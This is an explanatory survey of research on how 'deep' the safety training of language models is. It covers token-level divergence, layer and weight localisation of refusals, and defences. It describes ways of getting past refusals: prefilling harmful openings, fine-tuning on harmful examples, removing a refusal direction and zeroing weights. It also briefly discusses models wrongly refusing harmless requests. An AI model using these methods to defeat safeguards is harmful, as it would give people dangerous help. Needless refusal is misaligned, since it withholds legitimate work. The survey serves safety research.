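# The different senses of "depth" in the safety training of language models

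## Seven things that "depth" can mean

Safety training, or safety alignment, is how companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse requests for dangerous or illegal help. Since 2024, many researchers have called this training "shallow" and proposed ways to make it "deep". But these words refer to at least seven different measurements, and a model can be deep by one and shallow by another. This is one reason published claims about depth appear to contradict each other.

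### Tokens, layers, weights and training

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. A reply of 300 tokens takes 300 of these predictions, and each depends on the user's request and every token already in the reply. The opening of a reply therefore strongly influences the rest. Once a reply begins with "I cannot", the natural continuation is an apology or an explanation, whether the model or somebody else wrote those words.

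The model is a neural network, which computes its output in successive layers, often several dozen of them. Each layer receives a list of numbers for every token, transforms it and passes it on. These numbers, called activations, differ with every input. How each layer transforms them depends on the model's weights, or parameters, which number in the billions and stay the same from one input to the next. Researchers also study units larger than a single weight but smaller than a layer. These include the neuron, which in safety studies often means one row or column of a table of weights, and the attention head, which brings in information from earlier tokens. "Deep learning" is named after the layers, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. "Deep" therefore had a technical sense before anyone applied it to safety.

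Developers set the weights in two stages. In pretraining, they run the network over an enormous collection of text and gradually adjust the weights so that it predicts each next token better. The resulting base model continues text fluently but has no settled habit of declining requests. If the text is a question about how to break into a house, an answer is one plausible continuation. In post-training, developers train the model to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning) or reward the answers that people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback). The examples include harmful requests for which the right answer is a refusal. The model is then called the aligned model, and "aligned" in this literature usually means only that a model has been through post-training.

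Two frequently discussed ways to get past a model's refusals are fine-tuning and jailbreaking. Fine-tuning is further training. Anyone who has a copy of the weights, or whose provider sells training as a service, can train the model on other data, which may weaken or remove the refusals, intentionally or by accident. A jailbreak is a prompt worded so that the model complies with a request it would normally refuse, and it leaves the weights unchanged.

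### The seven senses

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) made the phrase "shallow safety alignment" standard in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They called alignment shallow when it changes the base model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens of a response. A deeply aligned model, in their usage, can still refuse even after it has begun a harmful response.

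They illustrated the worry with an extreme case. Suppose that training reduces the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero but changes nothing else, and that the rest of the answer, given that first token, still has a probability of one. The whole answer then has a probability of zero, and the model looks safe in ordinary use. But anyone who can supply the first token gets the rest. Supplying the start of a response for the model to continue is called prefilling.

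Near the end of the same paper, Qi and colleagues wrote that safety depth "may be multi-dimensional". They named another dimension, whether a model keeps its safety properties after adaptation, meaning further training for a new purpose. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) traces how researchers later extended the idea of shallow alignment to safety behaviour that a few attention heads or neurons carry. *ShallowDefend* and *SAVeR$^2$*, both from autumn 2026, still use the token sense. Readers of a new paper therefore have to check its method to find out which sense it uses.

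| Sense | What researchers measure | Test | Unit of the result | What "deep" would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-position depth | Next-token predictions of the aligned model and its base model | Run both models along the same harmful answer and compare them at each position | KL divergence (how far one probability distribution departs from another) per position | The predictions still differ far into the answer |
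| Layer location | Activations at each layer | Alter or swap one layer's activations and see whether refusal changes | A layer number and the size of the effect, often on a scale from 0 to 1 | Unsettled: late layers, or many layers |
| Parameter sparsity | Weights, neurons or attention heads | Disable the ones that matter most for refusal until refusal fails | Share of weights, or number of neurons or heads | No small subset carries the refusal |
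| Fine-tuning resistance | Behaviour after more training | Train on stated data, then repeat the harmful requests | Examples or training steps needed, or the share of requests fulfilled afterwards | Refusal survives long training, even on harmful data |
| Adversarial-prompt resistance | Behaviour on hostile inputs, weights unchanged | Run stated attacks with a stated number of attempts | Attack success rate: the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils, as a stated judge scores them | Few successes, even for a skilled and patient attacker |
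| Generalisation to novel contexts | Behaviour in unfamiliar situations, with no attacker | Change the language, format or task from those in training | Failure rate in new situations against the rate in familiar ones | The behaviour carries over |
| Capability removal | The knowledge or skill itself | Get past the refusal and try to draw the capability out | Score on a test of the skill, against a model that never had it | The two models score alike |

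Results about token positions, layers or parameters show where training had an effect. Predicting how the model will behave under attack requires a further argument. Qi and colleagues argued, for example, that alignment located in the first few tokens should also be easy to fine-tune away. Testing that hypothesis requires measuring both where the alignment is and how easily fine-tuning removes it.

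The places are also distinct. In one experiment, *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examines the activations of a fixed layer, layer 15 of a Llama model, after different numbers of generated tokens. "Depth" there means only the number of tokens.

The word "depth" is confusing when applied to layers. Engineers call later layers deeper, so a refusal that forms just before the output would count as deep, but the same finding could equally support the complaint that refusal is added only at the end. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* instead describes a group of consecutive layers in the middle of the network that distinguish malicious questions from normal ones.

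With parameters, the difficulty is choosing the size of the unit. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, note that researchers have defined "safety regions" as sets of single weights, neurons, whole layers, or parts of the small matrices that a low-compute form of fine-tuning adds to the model and trains. They see no consensus on the right level, and a percentage of weights does not translate into a percentage of neurons. They also want a change to a safety region to alter safety behaviour without affecting the model's other abilities. This is sensible because enough damage to any model will stop it doing anything, including refusing. Some researchers look outside the weights and study a refusal direction, which *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) describes as a direction in the activations that an experimenter can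 remove to prevent refusals or add to provoke them.

Fine-tuning, hostile prompts and new contexts all put pressure on the model's behaviour, and a result about any of them means little without a description of the pressure. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, records attack results together with the target model, the judge, the attacker's access and the number of attempts, and keeps only a narrower claim when a study omits such details. Broader terms tend to blur these differences. In the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, "robustness" covers safe behaviour in a wide range of circumstances, including under deliberate attack. The meaning of "tampering" also varies. In the glossary, it means only secret interference with a system's development, while many researchers who test open models use it for any change to the weights or activations,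 including fine-tuning.

Depth can also mean capability removal, which concerns what is left in the model once the refusal is out of the way. A model that learned how locks work and then learned to refuse questions about them still has the knowledge, though in ordinary use it may look identical to a model that never learned it. Even if a refusal depends on only a few weights, that does not prove that the knowledge behind it is intact. Some accounts hold that safety training changes a model's output without fully changing the underlying representations, and Ulurmak and Kurban treat these accounts as hypotheses about particular models and interventions.

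The different senses of depth in safety training have accumulated one paper at a time. *Believe It or Not* (2025), a related study of facts that experimenters implant in language models, divides the depth of a belief from the start into generality, robustness and internal representations.

### One invented model, seven tests

Suppose the developer of a model named Larch has tried thousands of harmful requests on it, all phrased plainly in English, and Larch has refused every one. One of these requests asked how to break into a house.

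To measure token-position depth, a researcher runs Larch and its base model along a ready-made harmful answer to the request and compares their predictions at the first, tenth and two-hundredth tokens. If they differ only at the start, Larch is shallow in Qi and colleagues' sense. If they still differ at the two-hundredth token, the difference may be only in tone or layout, so she also prefills the first part of the harmful answer and checks whether Larch returns to refusing. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) might not consider even a good result on this test sufficient. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, they argue that a harmful passage can enter a response at any point, including after a long refusal, and suggest that depth is therefore not the basic quantity.

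To measure layer location, the researcher runs Larch twice, once on the burglary request and once on a harmless request of similar form. She copies the activations of a single layer from the harmful run into the harmless one and checks whether Larch now leans towards refusing the harmless request. She repeats this for each layer. Nguyen and colleagues use this method, which is called activation patching. On the usual scale, 0 means that the copied activations made no difference and 1 means that they transferred the whole behaviour.

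For parameter sparsity, she ranks Larch's weights by how much each seems to contribute to refusing, then sets the top 0.1 per cent to zero, then the top 1 per cent, and so on until the refusals stop. She also has to check along the way that Larch can still do arithmetic and write a sensible email. The result can differ from that of the token test. A small group of weights could trigger a refusal at any position in a response, which would make Larch deep in tokens but very sparse in parameters. The reverse is also possible, with millions of weights all helping to produce the same two opening words.

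Fine-tuning resistance depends on the data used for fine-tuning. One team might continue Larch's training on a company's customer-service logs, with nothing harmful in them, and another on pairs of harmful questions and full answers. Larch could keep refusing harmful requests however long it trained on the logs, but stop refusing after training on a few dozen of the harmful pairs. Both teams would have measured fine-tuning resistance, but "Larch resists fine-tuning" would be true only of the first experiment.

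Without changing the weights, an attacker can reword the burglary request, disguise it or spread it over several messages. The tester has to decide in advance which attacks to try, how many attempts to allow and what the judge will count as a success. If Larch agrees to help but gives useless advice, some judges will count the attack as a success and others will not.

Now suppose somebody asks for the same instructions in Portuguese. If she is looking for a gap in Larch's training, her request is an adversarial prompt. If she simply speaks Portuguese, it is a novel context, and Larch's perfect record in English is not direct evidence of how it will respond. The wording may be the same in both cases, but the sampling differs. An attacker searches for the worst input and needs only one, whereas a test of generalisation estimates how often Larch fails across the situations that come up in ordinary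 use. Some of those situations may contain no request to refuse. For example, Larch might be operating a computer as an agent, and a routine job might include a harmful step that no user spelled out.

The researcher still has to find out whether Larch has any knowledge of breaking into houses at all. To do this, she first removes the refusals, by whichever method works best, and then compares Larch's answers with those of a similar model whose training text never mentioned locks or burglary. If she removes the refusals by fine-tuning, a good score could mean that Larch had the knowledge all along or that it has just acquired it, because enough training on locksmiths' manuals would teach the subject to any model. To tell the two apart, she can give the comparison model the same training and see whether it learns as fast.

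## Comparing aligned and unaligned models token by token

Qi and colleagues based their claim about shallow alignment on the first test described for Larch, which compares the predictions of an aligned model and its base model at each token of the same prewritten harmful answer. The researchers fed both models the next token of that answer regardless of what they had predicted, then compared them again. They needed a prewritten answer because an aligned model left to itself usually refuses, and a refusal doesn't show how the model would behave halfway through a harmful answer.

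At position *k*, the difference between the two models is the KL divergence

$$D_k=\sum_{v}\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

Here *x* is the request, *y* is the prepared answer, and *y*<sub><*k*</sub> is the part of the answer before position *k*. The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary, and each π is a model's probability that *v* is the next token. The result is zero when the two models make identical predictions, and it grows as the aligned model puts more probability on tokens that had little under the base model. Researchers average the result over many requests and plot the average against *k*.

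### A three-token example

In this example, a harmful answer is three tokens long, and at each position a model can produce only the next harmful token or a token that begins a refusal. The table compares a base model with two invented aligned models.

| | Base model | Shallow model | Deep model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first harmful token | 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.093 |
| Probability of the second, given the first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.093 |
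| Probability of the third, given the first two | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.093 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.648 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| Probability of the rest, once someone supplies the first token | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.009 |
| KL divergence from the base model at positions 1, 2 and 3 | – | 1.60, 0, 0 | 1.17, 1.79, 1.79 |

Both aligned models write the complete harmful answer about eight times in 10,000, so a tester who counts complete harmful answers would rate them equally safe. The shallow model's low rate comes entirely from the first position. If someone else supplies the first token of the harmful answer, the shallow model finishes it 81 per cent of the time, the same rate as the base model, whereas the deep model finishes it less than 1 per cent of the time. Measuring the divergence at positions 2 and 3 reveals this difference without attacking either model.

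### The 2024 measurements

Qi and colleagues studied Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, small open models from Meta and Google that are now mainly of historical interest. They used 330 harmful instructions from the HEx-PHI benchmark, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer was harmful.

The aligned models refused in nearly uniform wording. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1 per cent of cases, and the aligned Gemma opened with "I am unable" in 96.7 per cent. The base models gave far fewer harmful answers when they had to begin with such openings. Without a required opening, the Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the instructions. The rate fell to 14.4 per cent when its answer had to begin with "I apologize", and to 2.1 per cent with "I apologize, but I cannot". The longer opening reduced the Gemma base model's rate from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent.

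A model can evidently learn how a refusal continues from ordinary text alone. A developer could therefore make a base model look safe by changing little more than the first words of its responses. The divergence measurement tested whether real safety training had done this.

For that measurement, the team had a jailbroken GPT-3.5-Turbo write harmful answers to the 330 instructions. On these answers, both aligned models differed from their base models far more over the first few tokens than later. Lyu and colleagues attribute this pattern to training updates that concentrate on the opening tokens of a refusal. From this, they predict that an aligned model will continue a harmful opening if someone supplies one that extends past the point where the aligned and base models converge.

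Prefilling is a way to test that forecast. *J-Anchor* (2026), a study of defences against prefilling, distinguishes short fixed prefills, such as an agreeable opening phrase, from deep prefills that contain several sentences or part of an answer. Qi and colleagues used the first tokens of their prepared harmful answers and varied how many they supplied. The table gives the share of attempts that produced harmful content from Llama-2-7B-Chat, before and after the extra training described below.

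| Harmful tokens supplied | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

Without any prefill, the original model's rate of harmful responses was close to zero. Prefilling five harmful tokens produced about three-quarters of the total rise, and the rate stayed almost flat beyond 20 tokens, which fits the divergence result well. Even with 40 harmful tokens prefilled, the judge found nothing harmful in over two-fifths of the attempts. The base model, with no prefill and no safety training, had reached only 68.6 per cent, so prefilling removed most of the protection that training had added, though perhaps not all of it.

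### Training a model to change course

If ordinary safety training teaches a model only how to begin its answer, the obvious remedy is to teach it to stop partway through a harmful one. Qi and colleagues built 256 examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. They gave the model the request and the first *k* tokens of the harmful answer, and trained it to produce the refusal from that point. Half the time *k* was zero, which is ordinary refusal training. Otherwise they drew it at random from 1 to 100, so the harmful answer broke off mid-sentence and a refusal followed. No human annotator would naturally write such text, and a model that has learned to refuse at once rarely produces a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover.

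To keep the model useful, the researchers mixed in harmless instructions paired with the original model's answers. These pairs carried 80 per cent of the weight in the training objective. Meta had not published its post-training process, so the researchers could not add the new examples to it and instead trained the finished chat model further.

The divergence from the base model rose substantially at later positions in the harmful answers. Prefilling became far less effective, as the table shows, and the model's win rate in a standard comparison of answer quality fell only from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent. This is good evidence that one can deliberately change token-position depth and that doing so affects behaviour. However, the test favoured the model, because it had been trained to recover from up to 100 harmful tokens and the longest prefill in the table is 40.

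### Prefills of hundreds or thousands of tokens

*Any-Depth Alignment* extends the test well beyond that range. It fine-tunes a GPT model to answer harmful questions at length, producing answers that average more than 3,500 tokens. It then gives the model under test the first part of each answer, lets it write 50 more tokens, and searches those tokens for refusal phrases.

On one benchmark, a prefill of 25 tokens cut the refusal rates of ordinary aligned models from nearly 100 per cent to below 10, including that of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4, which the paper describes as strongly and deeply aligned, refused less than a quarter of the time after 100 tokens. After 500 tokens, the aligned nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 refused between 0 and 1.3 per cent of the time across four benchmarks, compared with 47 to 61 per cent for a version trained on recovery examples like those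 of Qi and colleagues. Recovery training therefore still helped well past the lengths in its examples, but its protection was weakening. The paper describes an arms race in which deeper training only moves the point of failure.

These figures cannot be compared directly with the 2024 ones, because a keyword search counts a vague, harmless continuation as a failure to refuse, while a judge of harmfulness would count it as safe. The share of answers without a refusal phrase can therefore be higher than the share that would help an attacker.

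Chat software marks the start of each reply with a few formatting tokens, known as the assistant header. When this header was inserted again in the middle of a harmful answer, as though a new reply were starting, many models refused to continue. A defence based on this result makes a temporary copy of the conversation about every 100 tokens, inserts the header and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If a refusal appears, the software stops the answer. Otherwise, it discards the copy and carries on. With 500 harmful tokens already in place, this defence raised the refusal rate of the Gemma model to between 79 and 94 per cent and that of Claude Sonnet 4 to over 95 per cent.

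A second version of the defence generates no extra text. It passes the model's activations at the inserted header to a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to separate harmful answers from harmless ones. The probe detected nearly all harmful prefills at every length up to 2,500 tokens. It worked even on a DeepSeek model that often failed to refuse when it generated text after the header. Activations at the last ordinary token of the answer were much less informative.

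A model can be several hundred tokens into a harmful answer, with almost no chance of stopping, while its activations still contain a usable signal that the answer is harmful. The harmful texts used to train the probe and those used in the prefilling tests both came from a jailbroken GPT model, so the probe may partly be detecting that model's style. However, style is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the probe also worked on harmful answers that the attacked models had written themselves. In that test, it cut the average success rate of four prompt-based attacks on Gemma 2 from over 50 per cent to 2 per cent. It remains unclear how much of the signal comes from safety training, since all the models in the experiment had been through post-training and a base model may also represent the difference between harmful and harmless text.

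### Similar curves that compare different things

Several papers from 2026 contain plots that look like the one from 2024, but such a curve depends on which two models the researchers compare and which text they use.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, compared a small Qwen3 model with a copy given extra safety instructions, using 500 of the plain model's own responses to harmful requests. The divergence peaked within the first 10 tokens and faded after about 30, so it is concentrated early even when the models differ in their instructions rather than their training. Openers such as "Sure", "Here" and "Certainly" carried much more divergence than their position alone would predict, as did formatting marks such as the asterisks that produce bold type. Part of the apparent effect of position therefore comes from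 vocabulary. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) takes the analysis of vocabulary further by comparing aligned and base models along the aligned model's own safe answers and ranking tokens by identity.

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, replaced KL divergence with a narrower quantity. Their training method, Staged-Competence, is a variant of direct preference optimisation, which shows a model pairs of safe and unsafe responses and makes the safe one more probable relative to the unsafe one. Staged-Competence presents the pairs in three stages from easy to hard. A pair counts as easy if the untrained model's own answer already resembles the safe response more than the unsafe one. To measure depth, the authors looked only at the token that actually comes next in an unsafe response:

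$$\delta_k=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{unaligned}}(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

A positive value of this measure, called suppression, means that training made the unsafe token less likely. Over positions 20 to 100, average suppression was 3.3 with standard preference training and 9.0 with Staged-Competence. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a typical unsafe token became about 27 times less likely with standard training and about 8,000 times less likely with Staged-Competence.

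The paper also reports that suppression summed over the whole response roughly tripled, but that sum doesn't measure depth. It is the logarithm of the factor by which the whole response became less probable. In the three-token example, it is about 6.7 for both the shallow and the deep model. Only the breakdown by position distinguishes the two, so the figure for positions 20 to 100 is the relevant one.

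Even that figure needs careful interpretation, because preference training directly rewards a model for making unsafe responses less probable, and the 200 responses measured came from the same dataset as the training pairs, although the model had not trained on them. The "unaligned" starting point was also unusual, a chat model with its refusals removed rather than a base model.

Prefilling provides a more independent check. Compared with standard preference training, Staged-Competence cut the success rate of a prefilling attack from 41.6 to 29.1 per cent on a Llama 3 model, from 60.0 to 23.5 per cent on a Qwen3 model and from 34.2 to 15.3 per cent on a Yi model. Kumar and colleagues attribute these reductions to deeper suppression. This is reasonable, but the same models also became safer on harmful requests with no prefill, so a general improvement in safety could account for some of the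 reduction.

### Making the early decision explicit

*ShallowDefend* takes the opposite approach, arguing that if a short span near the start of a response settles the rest, the developer might as well use it. Its model writes an assessment of what the user wants, then a one-word decision such as COMPLY or REFUSE, and only then a reply. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for handling the last turn of a conversation correctly.

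To see what this training changed, the paper compares the trained model with an untrained one given the same instructions to assess and decide. The two models diverged throughout the stretch where the assessment would normally be, not only in the first few tokens. The divergence peaked near the usual position of the decision and then faded. The paper concludes that the safety-relevant change has moved from the refusal phrase to the assessment and decision.

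The method weakens this reading. The fixed text for the comparison was a reply from the original model, which had no instructions to assess or decide, so the reply would not normally contain an assessment or a decision. The decision marked on the plot shows where the trained model places it in its own responses. The peak therefore falls at the same token position as that decision, but the two models were not reading a decision at that point.

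Their experiments on the decision itself are more convincing. Forcing the untrained models to write REFUSE made every reply safe, which repeats the 2024 result with a label in place of an apology. Forcing COMPLY made the untrained models' safety collapse, while the trained models stayed much safer, so training had changed more than the choice of label. When the start of a harmful reply was prefilled after a forced REFUSE, a few tokens undid most of the untrained models' protection. The trained Llama model held up well against short prefills and weakened gradually, but the trained Qwen3 model gained little. The paper acknowledges that the method, designed for attackers who control only the user's messages, does not protect against someone who can write at will into the model's side of the conversation.

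### Models that reason before they answer

In 2024, a model's response usually began with the answer. Reasoning models first write out their reasoning, often for hundreds or thousands of tokens, and then give the answer. For these models, "first tokens" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies whether it refers to the reasoning or the answer.

*First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of Llama and Qwen that DeepSeek had trained to reason. It tracked how strongly each model's activations pointed in directions associated with refusal, derived from ordinary chat models of the same families. While the models read a harmful request, the refusal signal in the reasoning models roughly followed that in their chat counterparts. At the first generated token it dropped, steeply in the Llama version and much less in the smaller of the two Qwen versions. Most responses opened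 with a word like "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model later refused.

The team then forced the reasoning to begin with a single safety-related token, such as "Safety". Harmful answers on one benchmark fell from 37.4 to 4.5 per cent for the Llama version and from 49.2 to 20.1 per cent for the smaller Qwen version. Longer prefixes of up to eight tokens did no better overall. The result resembles that of the refusal opening, except that the supplied word begins the model's reasoning and the model can still comply.

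Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested whether a model's reasoning changes whether it refuses. They trained a linear probe on the activations at the first reasoning token of four open models to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. Given one refusal and one compliant answer chosen at random, the probe told them apart correctly 84 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The first word itself was almost useless for predicting refusal. They also cut the reasoning off at various points and sampled eight final answers from each point. After the first fifth of the reasoning, the eight answers nearly always had the same outcome. Turning reasoning off left the usual outcome unchanged for 70 to 97 per cent of prompts.

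The two studies are consistent. Without intervention, these models seldom change course once they have begun to reason, but a single token at the start can redirect them. Ri and colleagues note that deciding early is not necessarily a fault, since many requests are plainly harmful or plainly harmless. Still, a long passage of apparent deliberation is weak evidence that safety training acts throughout the response.

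The start of the answer still matters. *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (2026) tested three frontier models and found that planted reasoning had almost no effect unless the attacker also supplied the start of the answer, and that Claude Haiku 4.5 was nearly immune even then.

Divergence curves are harder to interpret for reasoning models. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models with separate rewards for safe reasoning, safe answers and consistency between the two. They report high divergence from the original model across both the reasoning and the answer on harmful requests. Their average at position *k* includes only responses with at least *k* tokens, so later positions are averaged over fewer and longer responses. Since reasoning varies in length, position 300 may also fall in the reasoning of one response and the answer of another. Counting tokens separately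 from the start of the reasoning and the start of the answer would make the curve easier to interpret.

### What a late divergence leaves open

A high divergence late in an answer may have nothing to do with safety. The formatting marks found by Fu and colleagues show how easily layout can add to the total. Plotting the same curve for harmless requests is a useful control. Sun and colleagues did this and found a low divergence, so a general change of style is a less likely explanation for their result.

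A low divergence is also ambiguous. Once a response has begun with "I apologize, but I cannot", a base model will usually continue the refusal, so the aligned model's predictions need not differ much from the base model's. The divergence curve is informative about danger only when it is measured on harmful text.

The curve also doesn't show where in the network the two models differ. A change in one layer and a change spread over thirty could produce the same predictions, and therefore the same curve. Information in a model's activations may also not show up in its output. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, the Gemma model almost never refused after 500 harmful tokens, although a probe on its activations could nearly always detect that the text was harmful.

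The comparison also doesn't show why a model refuses late. A model that breaks off a harmful answer may be responding to the harm, or it may have learned that a certain kind of text tends to end in an apology. It could learn either from recovery examples. Nor does a late divergence guarantee that the behaviour will last. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, 50 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions cut a recovery-trained model's refusal rate after a 100-token prefill from 90 to 10 per cent.

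## Locating refusal in layers and weights

Researchers study where refusal arises in a network by comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests, copying activations from one run into another, moving or deleting weights, or removing a direction from the activations. Some of these methods locate refusal in particular layers, while others measure how few weights need to change, or how simple a change can be, to stop the model from refusing.

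Each layer of a language model has attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Both read from the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token that passes from the first layer to the last, and add their output to it. In many models with seven or eight billion parameters, this list has 4,096 numbers at every layer.

### Comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests

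The simplest method is to give a model many harmful and harmless requests, record the activations at the last token of each, and look for the layer at which the two groups begin to differ. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers of Aligned Large Language Models*, did this with four small chat models, now dated. They computed the cosine similarity between the activations for pairs of requests at every layer. This is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and falls as the directions diverge. In the middle layers, the activations for a normal and a malicious question became clearly less similar than those for two normal questions. The pretrained versions of the models, where available, showed no such gap, so the team attributed it to safety training.

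To find the edges of this region, they scaled up the weights in a candidate group of layers and counted how many harmless but dangerous-sounding questions, such as how to kill a computer process, the model then refused. If adding one more layer to the group increased these refusals, they treated that layer as relevant to safety. The method pointed to layers 6 to 12 of the 32 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and layers 6 to 11 of the 18 in a small Gemma model.

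Later work supports the general location of these layers more than their exact boundaries. A different team, Li and colleagues, repeated the first step in 2026 with ten sets of requests and got consistent results, but they could not reproduce the second step. Three sets of requests did not lead them to a single group of layers. *SLDR* (2026) finds that strengthening some layers increases refusal while strengthening others decreases it, so a count for a whole group can hide opposite effects.

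A gap between activations, or a simple classifier trained on them, can show that activations contain information about harm, but not that the model uses it. In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained such classifiers on three chat models and could reliably tell malicious requests from harmless ones. But the classifiers grouped harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake with the malicious ones, so they had apparently learned something closer to whether a request sounds dangerous than whether it is.

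Some of the signal that separates harmful requests from harmless ones is vocabulary. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that a linear probe on the activations of aligned models ranked a harmful request above a harmless one about 95 to 98 per cent of the time. Probes on base models did so 91 to 94 per cent of the time, and a classifier that only counted words did so 83 to 85 per cent of the time.

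That last result seems to conflict with the absence of a gap in the pretrained models of 2024. A likely explanation is that cosine similarity compares whole activations, so a small difference along one direction barely changes it, whereas a probe is trained to detect that difference. If so, safety training enlarges a distinction that models have already learned from ordinary text.

### Copying activations from one run into another

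Activation patching, the layer test described for Larch, checks whether the model uses the information about harm in its activations. The result is the share of the gap in refusal probability, *p*, that the copied activations close:

$$\text{effect}=\frac{p_{\text{patched}}-p_{\text{harmless}}}{p_{\text{harmful}}-p_{\text{harmless}}}$$

Suppose that Larch refuses "How do I break into a house?" with probability 0.98 and "How do I break into acting?" with probability 0.02. If copying layer 10's activations from the house run into the acting run raises the acting prompt's refusal probability to 0.26, the effect is the increase of 0.24 divided by the original gap of 0.96, or 0.25.

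The result of activation patching depends on how much the researcher copies. The residual stream at layer 20 contains the contributions of every earlier layer, and at the last layer it contains everything the model needs for its next prediction. Copying the whole stream therefore has a large effect in late layers, whichever layers produced the refusal. The depth at which the effect begins to rise is more informative about where refusal is computed.

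Nguyen and colleagues found that the effect peaked in late layers in all three model families they studied. In Llama it rose from around the middle of the network, and they suggest that early layers detect harm while later ones carry out the refusal. The late peak only weakly supports this, since the effect would also be large near the end of a model in which refusal was already determined by layer 5. Copying the output of a single MLP or attention head largely avoids this problem. When they did this, the components that contributed most varied with the training method, and one attention head in Llama worked against refusal.

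Lee and colleagues copied activations between two models rather than between two requests. They fine-tuned six aligned models on up to 100 harmful examples, which removed nearly all refusals. They then ran each damaged model and its original on the same text, and at every token replaced one layer's activations in the damaged model with those of the original.

Copying activations at an early layer restored little refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal returned abruptly when the copying was done at around layer 15 to 17 of 32. Fine-tuning had also changed the layers above that point, but they could still turn the copied activations into a refusal. Copying activations from a harmless request instead restored almost no refusal, so the effect depended on what the activations contained.

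### Recognising harm and refusing

A model can recognise a harmful request without refusing it. Lee and colleagues trained their probes on the original models and applied them unchanged to the damaged ones, which refused almost nothing. The probes still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones between 75 and nearly 100 per cent of the time. But the signal had shifted, so in 49 of 72 tests the probe's original cut-off between harmful and harmless sorted at most 60 per cent of requests correctly. A later layer that responded only above some fixed level might therefore not have responded, even though the signal was still there.

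Mistaken refusals are the opposite failure, in which a model treats a question about killing a computer process as a threat and refuses to answer. Nguyen and colleagues cite two other studies with similar findings. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that models can encode harm and refusal separately, and Wu and colleagues (2026) divided refusal into recognition and execution.

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* identifies the layers where the representations of malicious and normal questions diverge, which is evidence about recognition. The patching experiment instead shows up to which layer the activations must be intact for the remaining layers to produce a refusal. In two Llama models with the same number of layers, the first method pointed to layers 6 to 12 in one and the second to layers 15 to 17 in the other. This order is consistent with recognition coming before refusal,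 but the models and methods differ too much for the comparison to settle it.

### Moving weights from an aligned model to an unaligned one

To find out which weights are responsible for refusals, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) built hybrid models in *Localizing Safety Alignment*. They took a model without safety training, replaced some of its weights with those of an aligned model of the same design, and counted how many harmful requests the hybrid refused.

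The paper used two pairs of models. The first was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and RealSafe-R1-7B, which was safety-trained on about 15,000 examples. The second was Llama-3.1-8B and a version fine-tuned on safety data. According to the paper, the fine-tuned version started from Llama's instruct variant, so the second pair may also differ in ordinary instruction training.

The test used requests that the aligned model refused and its partner answered, so the harmless requests in the table are ones the aligned model refuses by mistake. These results are for the RealSafe pair, with 100 requests of each kind.

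| Weights replaced | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 8 | 2 |
| All MLP weights | 61 | 33 |
| First half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| Second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |
| MLP weights of layers 8 to 11 | 13 | 1 |

The MLP weights transferred far more refusal than the attention weights (61 refusals versus 8), but the MLPs in this design also contain about seven times as many weights as the attention heads. These ratios are close, so the experiment doesn't show that an individual MLP weight matters more than an individual attention weight.

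Zong and colleagues also divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers. Starting with no blocks replaced, they replaced one more at each step, always choosing the one that produced the most refusals. They ran this search on three benchmarks for each of the two pairs, and layers 8 to 11 were chosen first in all six searches.

The margins behind this result were small. In four of the searches, layers 8 to 11 beat the next-best block by one refusal in 30 requests. In the other two, they tied with other blocks, and a secondary count of safe answers that weren't refusals broke the tie. On the larger set of 100 requests, layers 8 to 11 produced 13 refusals, compared with 11 for layers 20 to 23.

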